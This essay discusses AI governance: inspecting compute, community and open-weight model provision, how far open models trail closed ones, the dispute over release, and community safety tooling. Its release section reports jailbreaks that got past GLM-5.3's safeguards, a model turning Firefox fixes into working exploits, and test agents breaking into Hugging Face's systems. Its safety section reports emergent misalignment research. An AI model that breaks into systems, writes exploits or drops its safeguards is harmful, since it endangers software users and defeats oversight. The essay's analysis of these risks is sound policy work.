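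How reliable the inspections must be depends on the penalty. Let *G* be what a state gains from undetected cheating, *L* what it loses if caught, and *q* the chance of detection. Cheating doesn't pay if

q > G ÷ (G + L)

To deter cheating, the chance of detection must exceed 80 percent if a secret lead is worth four times the penalty, and 50 percent if the two are equal.

Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance of discovering each hidden data centre. A secret project that needs five has an 83 percent chance of being discovered, which is enough to deter cheating even with the smaller penalty. The chance falls to 51 percent with two data centres and 30 percent with one, and both are too low to deter cheating.

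Better algorithms will make it harder to control advanced AI by limiting computing power. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. A fixed limit on computing power would allow increasingly capable models. If states kept lowering the limit to prevent this, inspectors would have to watch many more data centres in many more countries.

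In arms control, states negotiated inspections for chemical weapons, with difficulty, but never agreed on a verification system for biological weapons, which a small laboratory can make. Frontier AI is still easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory because it needs huge data centres, but that advantage will shrink as training becomes cheaper.

Preparation also takes time. Even if every new chip had reliable monitoring features from 2027, many older chips without them would still be running around 2030, although they would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Inspectors would have to find those chips by other means, such as sales records and visits to data centres.

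## Community provision of advanced AI and its safety

People can already download powerful AI models without any agreement between states. Single firms supply the strongest of these models, so they are not community achievements in the way Linux is. Communities have also built large models, nearly always on chips that somebody else paid for. They have had more success with tools and tests for studying AI.

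### Who supplies open models

| Supplier | Who decides | Who pays | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, a research group | Its researchers, many of them volunteers at first | Donors of money and computing power | Community |
| BigScience, which built BLOOM | Hundreds of researchers | France for the computing, and employers for much of the work | Community, with public support |
| Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus | Researchers at Swiss public institutions | Mainly Switzerland | Closest to unilateral |
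| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) | Each firm | Each firm | Unilateral |
| Public AI Inference Utility | A non-profit project | Partners that donate computing power and money | Unilateral, with donated inputs |

EleutherAI is the clearest case of community provision. It began in 2020, when volunteers met on the chat service Discord to build an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave lent them chips, but the volunteers chose what to make. BigScience brought hundreds of researchers together for about a year to build BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022. The French state supplied the supercomputer, much as the Wikimedia Foundation supplies Wikipedia's servers, and the researchers made the decisions about the model.

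Apertus is harder to classify. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in 2025. The researchers chose the design themselves, which resembles bottom-up provision. But one country's public institutions provided nearly everything, and the project could not have continued without access to their supercomputer. It therefore seems closer to unilateral provision by a state.

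Firms that release model weights are unilateral suppliers. Anyone may modify a copy of Kimi, but only Moonshot AI decides what the next version will be and whether to publish it.

The Public AI Inference Utility runs open models from public institutions, including Apertus, so that people without suitable chips can use them through a website. Computing time is rival, so a free service like this needs usage limits or more donated chips as it grows. Its donors don't run the service together, so it counts as unilateral provision by a non-profit, like the charity's funding of the polio vaccines.

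Some open models are also more open than others. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A community can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it or fully check what went into it. The Apertus team published its data-preparation scripts, training code and intermediate versions as well as the weights.

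### Whether volunteers can share out the training

Community provision works best when the work divides into small, separate tasks. Ordinary AI training does not divide this way. In each step, many chips process different pieces of text, calculate how the model's weights should change, and combine their results before the next step begins. The chips therefore need very fast connections, and one failure can stop them all.

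*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest training run used up to 4,096 chips on a dedicated network. Coordinating that many chips reduced their efficiency to 80 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The engineers expected a failure every few hours, so they saved the model's state every 250 training steps. They also had to repair faults in the operating system, the chips' drivers and the storage system.

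The main run took about 6 million chip-hours. If 10,000 volunteers each lent an equally fast chip for two hours a day and lost no time to coordination, they would need 300 days to complete the same run. If their home graphics cards were a tenth as fast, they would need more than eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before they finished.

Other parts of the work are much easier to divide. People can collect texts in their own languages, write test questions and adapt a finished model to a particular use without waiting for one another. BigScience's hundreds of participants could share such tasks, but training the model still required one large computer.

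### Who pays for the computing power

| | BLOOM | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | 2022 | 2025 |
| **Largest version** | 176 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| **Computer** | Jean Zay, in France | Alps, in Switzerland |
| **Chips used at once** | 384 | Up to 4,096 |
| **Chip-hours** | About 1.1 million | About 6 million for the main run |
| **Total calculations** | About 3.9 × 10²³ planned | About 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
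| **Computing cost** | Equivalent to $2–5 million | About $12–18 million at assumed rental prices |

France gave BigScience 18 weeks of dedicated use of part of the Jean Zay supercomputer, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022). This allocation provided about 23 percent more computing than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training the model took three and a half months.

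The grant was worth about €3 million. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) notes that the final training run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which implies that the run cost about $1.2 million. Most of the rest went to experiments and smaller models. A community therefore has to pay for much more than the final training run.

The table's estimate for Apertus assumes a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour and leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs. Even so, split among 1,000 contributors, it would come to $12,000 to $18,000 each, and nobody would benefit unless the total was enough to train the model. Public money was decisive for both models because a single grant of computing time provided enough at once. A company could have donated the computing time instead, as EleutherAI's donors did, but the models EleutherAI trained with that help were much smaller.

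Even public supercomputers have limited room for such projects. The newest part of Jean Zay provides up to 12.75 million chip-hours a year for all its users. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training a French model with 7 billion parameters used about 5 percent of a year's supply. A training run like Apertus's would use nearly half, leaving much less for climate models, physics and medicine.

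The most advanced models are further out of reach. The European blueprint for a "CERN for AI" estimated that competing by 2026 would require 200,000 superchips, nearly fifty times as many chips as Apertus used, and each is more powerful. A community could match GPT-3's computing budget in 2022, but it would need a very different kind of donor to match today's leading companies.

### What contributors gain, and who keeps the model current

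Researchers gain publications, skills and a model whose internal workings they can study. They may also get a model for languages that firms neglect. Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it is not in English. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

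These benefits justify building some models, but not necessarily the most capable one. A hospital that wants a strong general model can download Kimi for free, so it has little reason to help pay for a rival. Communities are more likely to attract contributors when they supply something firms leave out, such as support for languages with few speakers, lawful training data or a full record of how they built the model.

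Programmers can fix one fault in Linux and keep the rest of the code, but a community whose AI model has fallen behind eventually has to train a new one. BigScience, which built BLOOM, had a fixed term and a single grant of computing time, so nobody had a duty to replace the model when it fell behind.

Running a model also costs money. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 percent named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer. Projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes an attempt to assemble an easy-to-use product entirely from open-source parts. This attempt addresses the same difficulty as the Public AI Inference Utility.

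### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry is testing whether many institutions can train a frontier AI model together. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* describes the aim as a shared model that members can adapt into versions they own and control.

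The method is a form of federated learning, in which participants train a model together without pooling their data:

1. Each site receives the current shared model.
2. It trains its own copy on local data for a while, without contacting the other sites.
3. It sends back the changed weights and keeps the sensitive data.
4. A central team merges the weights into a new shared model, and the cycle begins again.

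The designers call this "N + 1", meaning any number of sites plus one shared model. Because the sites exchange weights only occasionally, they don't need to share a building or have the very fast connections that Apertus relied on.

The project reported its first results on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models without moving training data between them. Merging half as often, with the same total amount of training, made the result about a third worse. Frequent merging improves the model but requires better connections, so some of the difficulty of ordinary training remains.

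Unequal equipment caused another problem. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, finished processing its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. If fast sites wait for slow ones, the slowest site determines everyone's speed, as in a weakest-link game, but if they don't, the slower site's data has little influence on the shared model. Tapestry limits how long any site will wait. When a site dropped out, the others continued without it.

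The researchers also trained a model further on texts from particular cultures. This changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. This matters for recruiting members, since many would join to get a model that suits their own society.

A model can memorise parts of its training text and later repeat them, so keeping data local doesn't by itself keep it private. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* lists this among the hard problems, along with mixed hardware and the method of merging.

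The members so far include Monash University in Australia, Stony Brook University in the United States, the firms Flower Labs and Aitomatic, and BharatGen, an Indian consortium of research institutes. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA are joining for the next phase. BharatGen brings by far the largest known resources, so this community project too may depend heavily on one state's money. Analytics India Magazine reported that BharatGen had secured 13,640 chips and close to ₹10 billion (roughly $110 million), the largest allocation in India. If all those chips worked on one model at Apertus's efficiency, they could repeat Apertus's main training run in under three weeks.

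Tapestry meets the definition of community provision as long as its members keep control of the rules and no single funder takes over. It still has to give institutions a reason to contribute instead of waiting for the finished model. Access can't be that reason if the shared model is open to everyone. But members, unlike outsiders, get a say in how the project is run and can make sure the training data includes their languages and fields.

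The project plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than summer 2027, and only if it has enough computing power, data and money. The first results show that independent institutions can train a model together, but not that they can compete with the leading companies.

Other groups admit participants more freely. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* reports a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained across the internet without permission to join. That is about the size of Apertus, which suggests that training no longer has to happen in a single data centre. But strangers can submit bad updates, so an open project also has to check what it receives. Tapestry reduces this problem by working with known members, but this excludes most potential contributors.

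### How far open models trail closed ones

Because firms release strong open-weight models, the world has open AI that is only months behind the best closed systems. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a common index.

| Comparison | Date of estimate | Delay |
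|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best from the United States | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Average for leading open models, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking ability | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

The two December figures are Raschka's. Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated the average for general ability in Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Lee and Barry (2026) made the October estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the July estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

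The delay grows each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka's figures for other major open-weight models, measured on the day their weights came out, range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 to 175 for Ergo, so the current gap isn't unusual.

All these comparisons use closed models that customers can buy, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were private. This may be because some developers trained their models on the public questions. The true gap may therefore be wider than the headline figures.

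The gap between open and closed models is nevertheless short enough for dangerous abilities to spread quickly. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the open model had matched Anthropic's model from June on three simulated networks built to test hacking. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become more capable.

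### Would the supply last?

The supply of open-weight models depends on a few firms, most of them Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, had open weights. Chinese firms built seven of those eight. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, but these figures suggest that users of open models rely heavily on Chinese suppliers.

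A firm can change its policy on open release at any time. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which gave it about twelve days as the only seller. It could wait twelve months with its next model, or never publish the weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, strongly promoted open release in 2024 but wrote a year later that the company would have to be careful about what it released.

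Firms release model weights to attract users and developers, weaken their rivals or sell related services. These benefits may not cover the cost of training indefinitely. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability. DeepSeek raised its list prices in August 2026, but open weights limit how much a firm can raise prices because other companies can run the same model and charge less.

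Governments could also end the supply of open-weight models. The Chinese government was reportedly considering export restrictions, and Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights but declined to adopt one.

Raschka's figures suggest that if only the Chinese firms stopped releasing open models, the best open model would at first be about three months further behind. If every firm stopped, the delay would grow from about three months to fifteen after a year. People could keep and adapt the models they had already downloaded, but communities could not soon replace the missing releases, since even Apertus used a small fraction of the computing power that frontier models need.

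Governments that value open models could reduce this dependence by funding several teams that know how to train them. They might also pay a firm to publish a model it has already trained. That could be much cheaper than training another, because the public would pay only for the sales the firm expected to lose. Either policy would require deciding which models are safe to release.

### The dispute over release

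The first argument for releasing a model openly is that more people can use it. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it and pay only for computing power. AISI found that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's models from late 2025 and early 2026, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not always perform as well, but such price differences can determine whether a small laboratory or a company in a poor country can use AI at all. Mozilla reports, for example, that farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants without an internet connection.

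Open weights also let researchers look inside a model, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments, which they can't do fully through a company's website. AISI's transparency team relies on this access for part of its safety research. Most releases leave out the training data, however, so outsiders can't fully learn why a model works the way it does.

Independence is the benefit communities value most. A supplier can change or withdraw a closed model that a hospital depends on, but it can't alter the hospital's own copy of an open one. Independence can also matter in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into them.

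Critics have strong recent evidence of misuse risk. When Mozilla repairs a security flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the new code before most users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such repairs and had it work backwards to the flaws. The model produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing each. A user could have lost files and saved passwords just by visiting a malicious page.

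Safeguards did little to prevent such uses. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI reached a similar conclusion about earlier open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but it usually complied when AISI's testers asked again.

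Better refusals would not solve this, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Once developers release the weights, they can no longer monitor users, ban some of them or repair a safeguard after an attack, as the developer of a closed model can. They also can't recall the copies if the model later proves more dangerous than the tests suggested.

How much harm this causes is less clear. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become freely available in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and there was little public evidence of disaster more than a month after its release. That was before "Black October", a wave of serious security flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely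 kept to this view but admitted to being nervous about it and thought "fine" may have been the wrong word.

Lambert is right that a working attack on Firefox is only one step towards harm, since the attacker still has to get victims to visit the page. The absence of a disaster is also evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a few months is a short trial, victims may not yet know they have been robbed, and the next open models will be stronger. We also can't infer much about biological weapons from experience with software, because immune systems can't be patched the way software can.

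Both sides of the debate over open models cite defence. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as criminal groups can. The months before open models catch up are therefore valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic's restricted programme had found more than 10,000 flaws by September, though repairing flaws takes longer than finding them.

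The evidence favours deciding model by model whether to release openly. Releasing a model that adds little to what people can already download creates large benefits and little new danger. The case for delay is much stronger when a model would be the first to make a serious attack easy. Each firm currently makes that judgement for everyone who would bear the risk, which is another example of the problem of public bads. The White House's voluntary reviews for hacking risk reportedly don't cover open models.

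### Safety tools, tests and research

Safety work suits communities much better than training frontier models does.

| Condition | Training a frontier model | Making safety tools and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Small, separate tasks | Mainly for data and later adaptation | Yes, since one person can write a test |
| Cost of one attempt | Thousands of chips for months | Often one computer and some paid queries |
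| Effort to combine contributions | High, even with methods like Tapestry's | Low for code, higher for expert questions |
| Effect of one failure | Can stop the run | Usually spoils only one test |
| Upkeep | A new model within months | Regular updates as models change |

EleutherAI's evaluation harness is a free program that runs many tests on models in a standard way, so that researchers can compare results. Contributors can add a test without rewriting the rest. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute released a similar program, Inspect, which it still supports. Outside contributors have since written many tests for Inspect, so the growing collection is partly a community product.

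Large groups can also write test questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in 2025. The exam measures knowledge and reasoning, not safe behaviour, but it shows how much work it takes to check contributed questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. Software rejected the questions that the models solved, and human experts reviewed about 13,000 of the rest. If each review took half an hour, the experts would need 6,500 hours, compared with 35,000 without the automatic filter.

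The reviewers still missed mistakes. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, later estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology questions. Contributors could earn prizes and authorship by writing questions but had much less to gain from checking other people's. The same imbalance leaves open-source software short of maintainers.

Independent researchers have made important discoveries with open models. In 2025, a group led by the non-profit Truthful AI found that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. The group saw this in GPT-4o, which it trained through OpenAI's paid customisation service, and in an open-weight model. Others soon reproduced the effect in open models with only half a billion parameters, small enough to train on a single chip.

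Communities can also work on the weaknesses of open release. EleutherAI and the AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model resisted attempts to retrain it on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, and its other abilities did not suffer. This protection is harder to remove than training to refuse requests. However, the model could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method is also less promising for preventing hacking, which draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

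That experiment required training models from scratch, which few volunteers can afford. Safety research that needs large training runs therefore depends on donated computing power, as BLOOM did. Such experiments need far less computing power than a frontier model, so a modest public grant could support many of them.

Firms also contribute. In July 2026, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with Microsoft, IBM, Dell and others to build open defensive tools. According to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. The alliance counts as community provision if its members make decisions together, even though none of them is a volunteer. If Nvidia made all the important decisions, the provision would be unilateral. Cisco has acted alone by releasing Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for security flaws.

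Above all, communities lack access to the newest closed models. Anyone can send questions to a model that a company sells, but outsiders usually can't inspect its weights, switch off its safeguards or test it before release. The company can also suspend accounts for suspicious requests, and a serious safety test may look much like an attack. Researchers can use open models instead, but these are at least a few months behind, and a method that detects deception in one model may fail in a more capable one.

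Communities also can't do all of this work in public. A detailed test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons could itself help somebody make one. A smaller, trusted group therefore has to keep such test questions private, along with any that developers might train their models on.

A community cannot make a developer use its tests or act on the results. The developers and governments that control access to new models could help by giving outside researchers supervised use of them, a promise not to suspend their access for running agreed tests, and enough computing time to run those tests. The developer would still decide whether to release a model that failed, unless a regulator or an agreement between states required it to wait.
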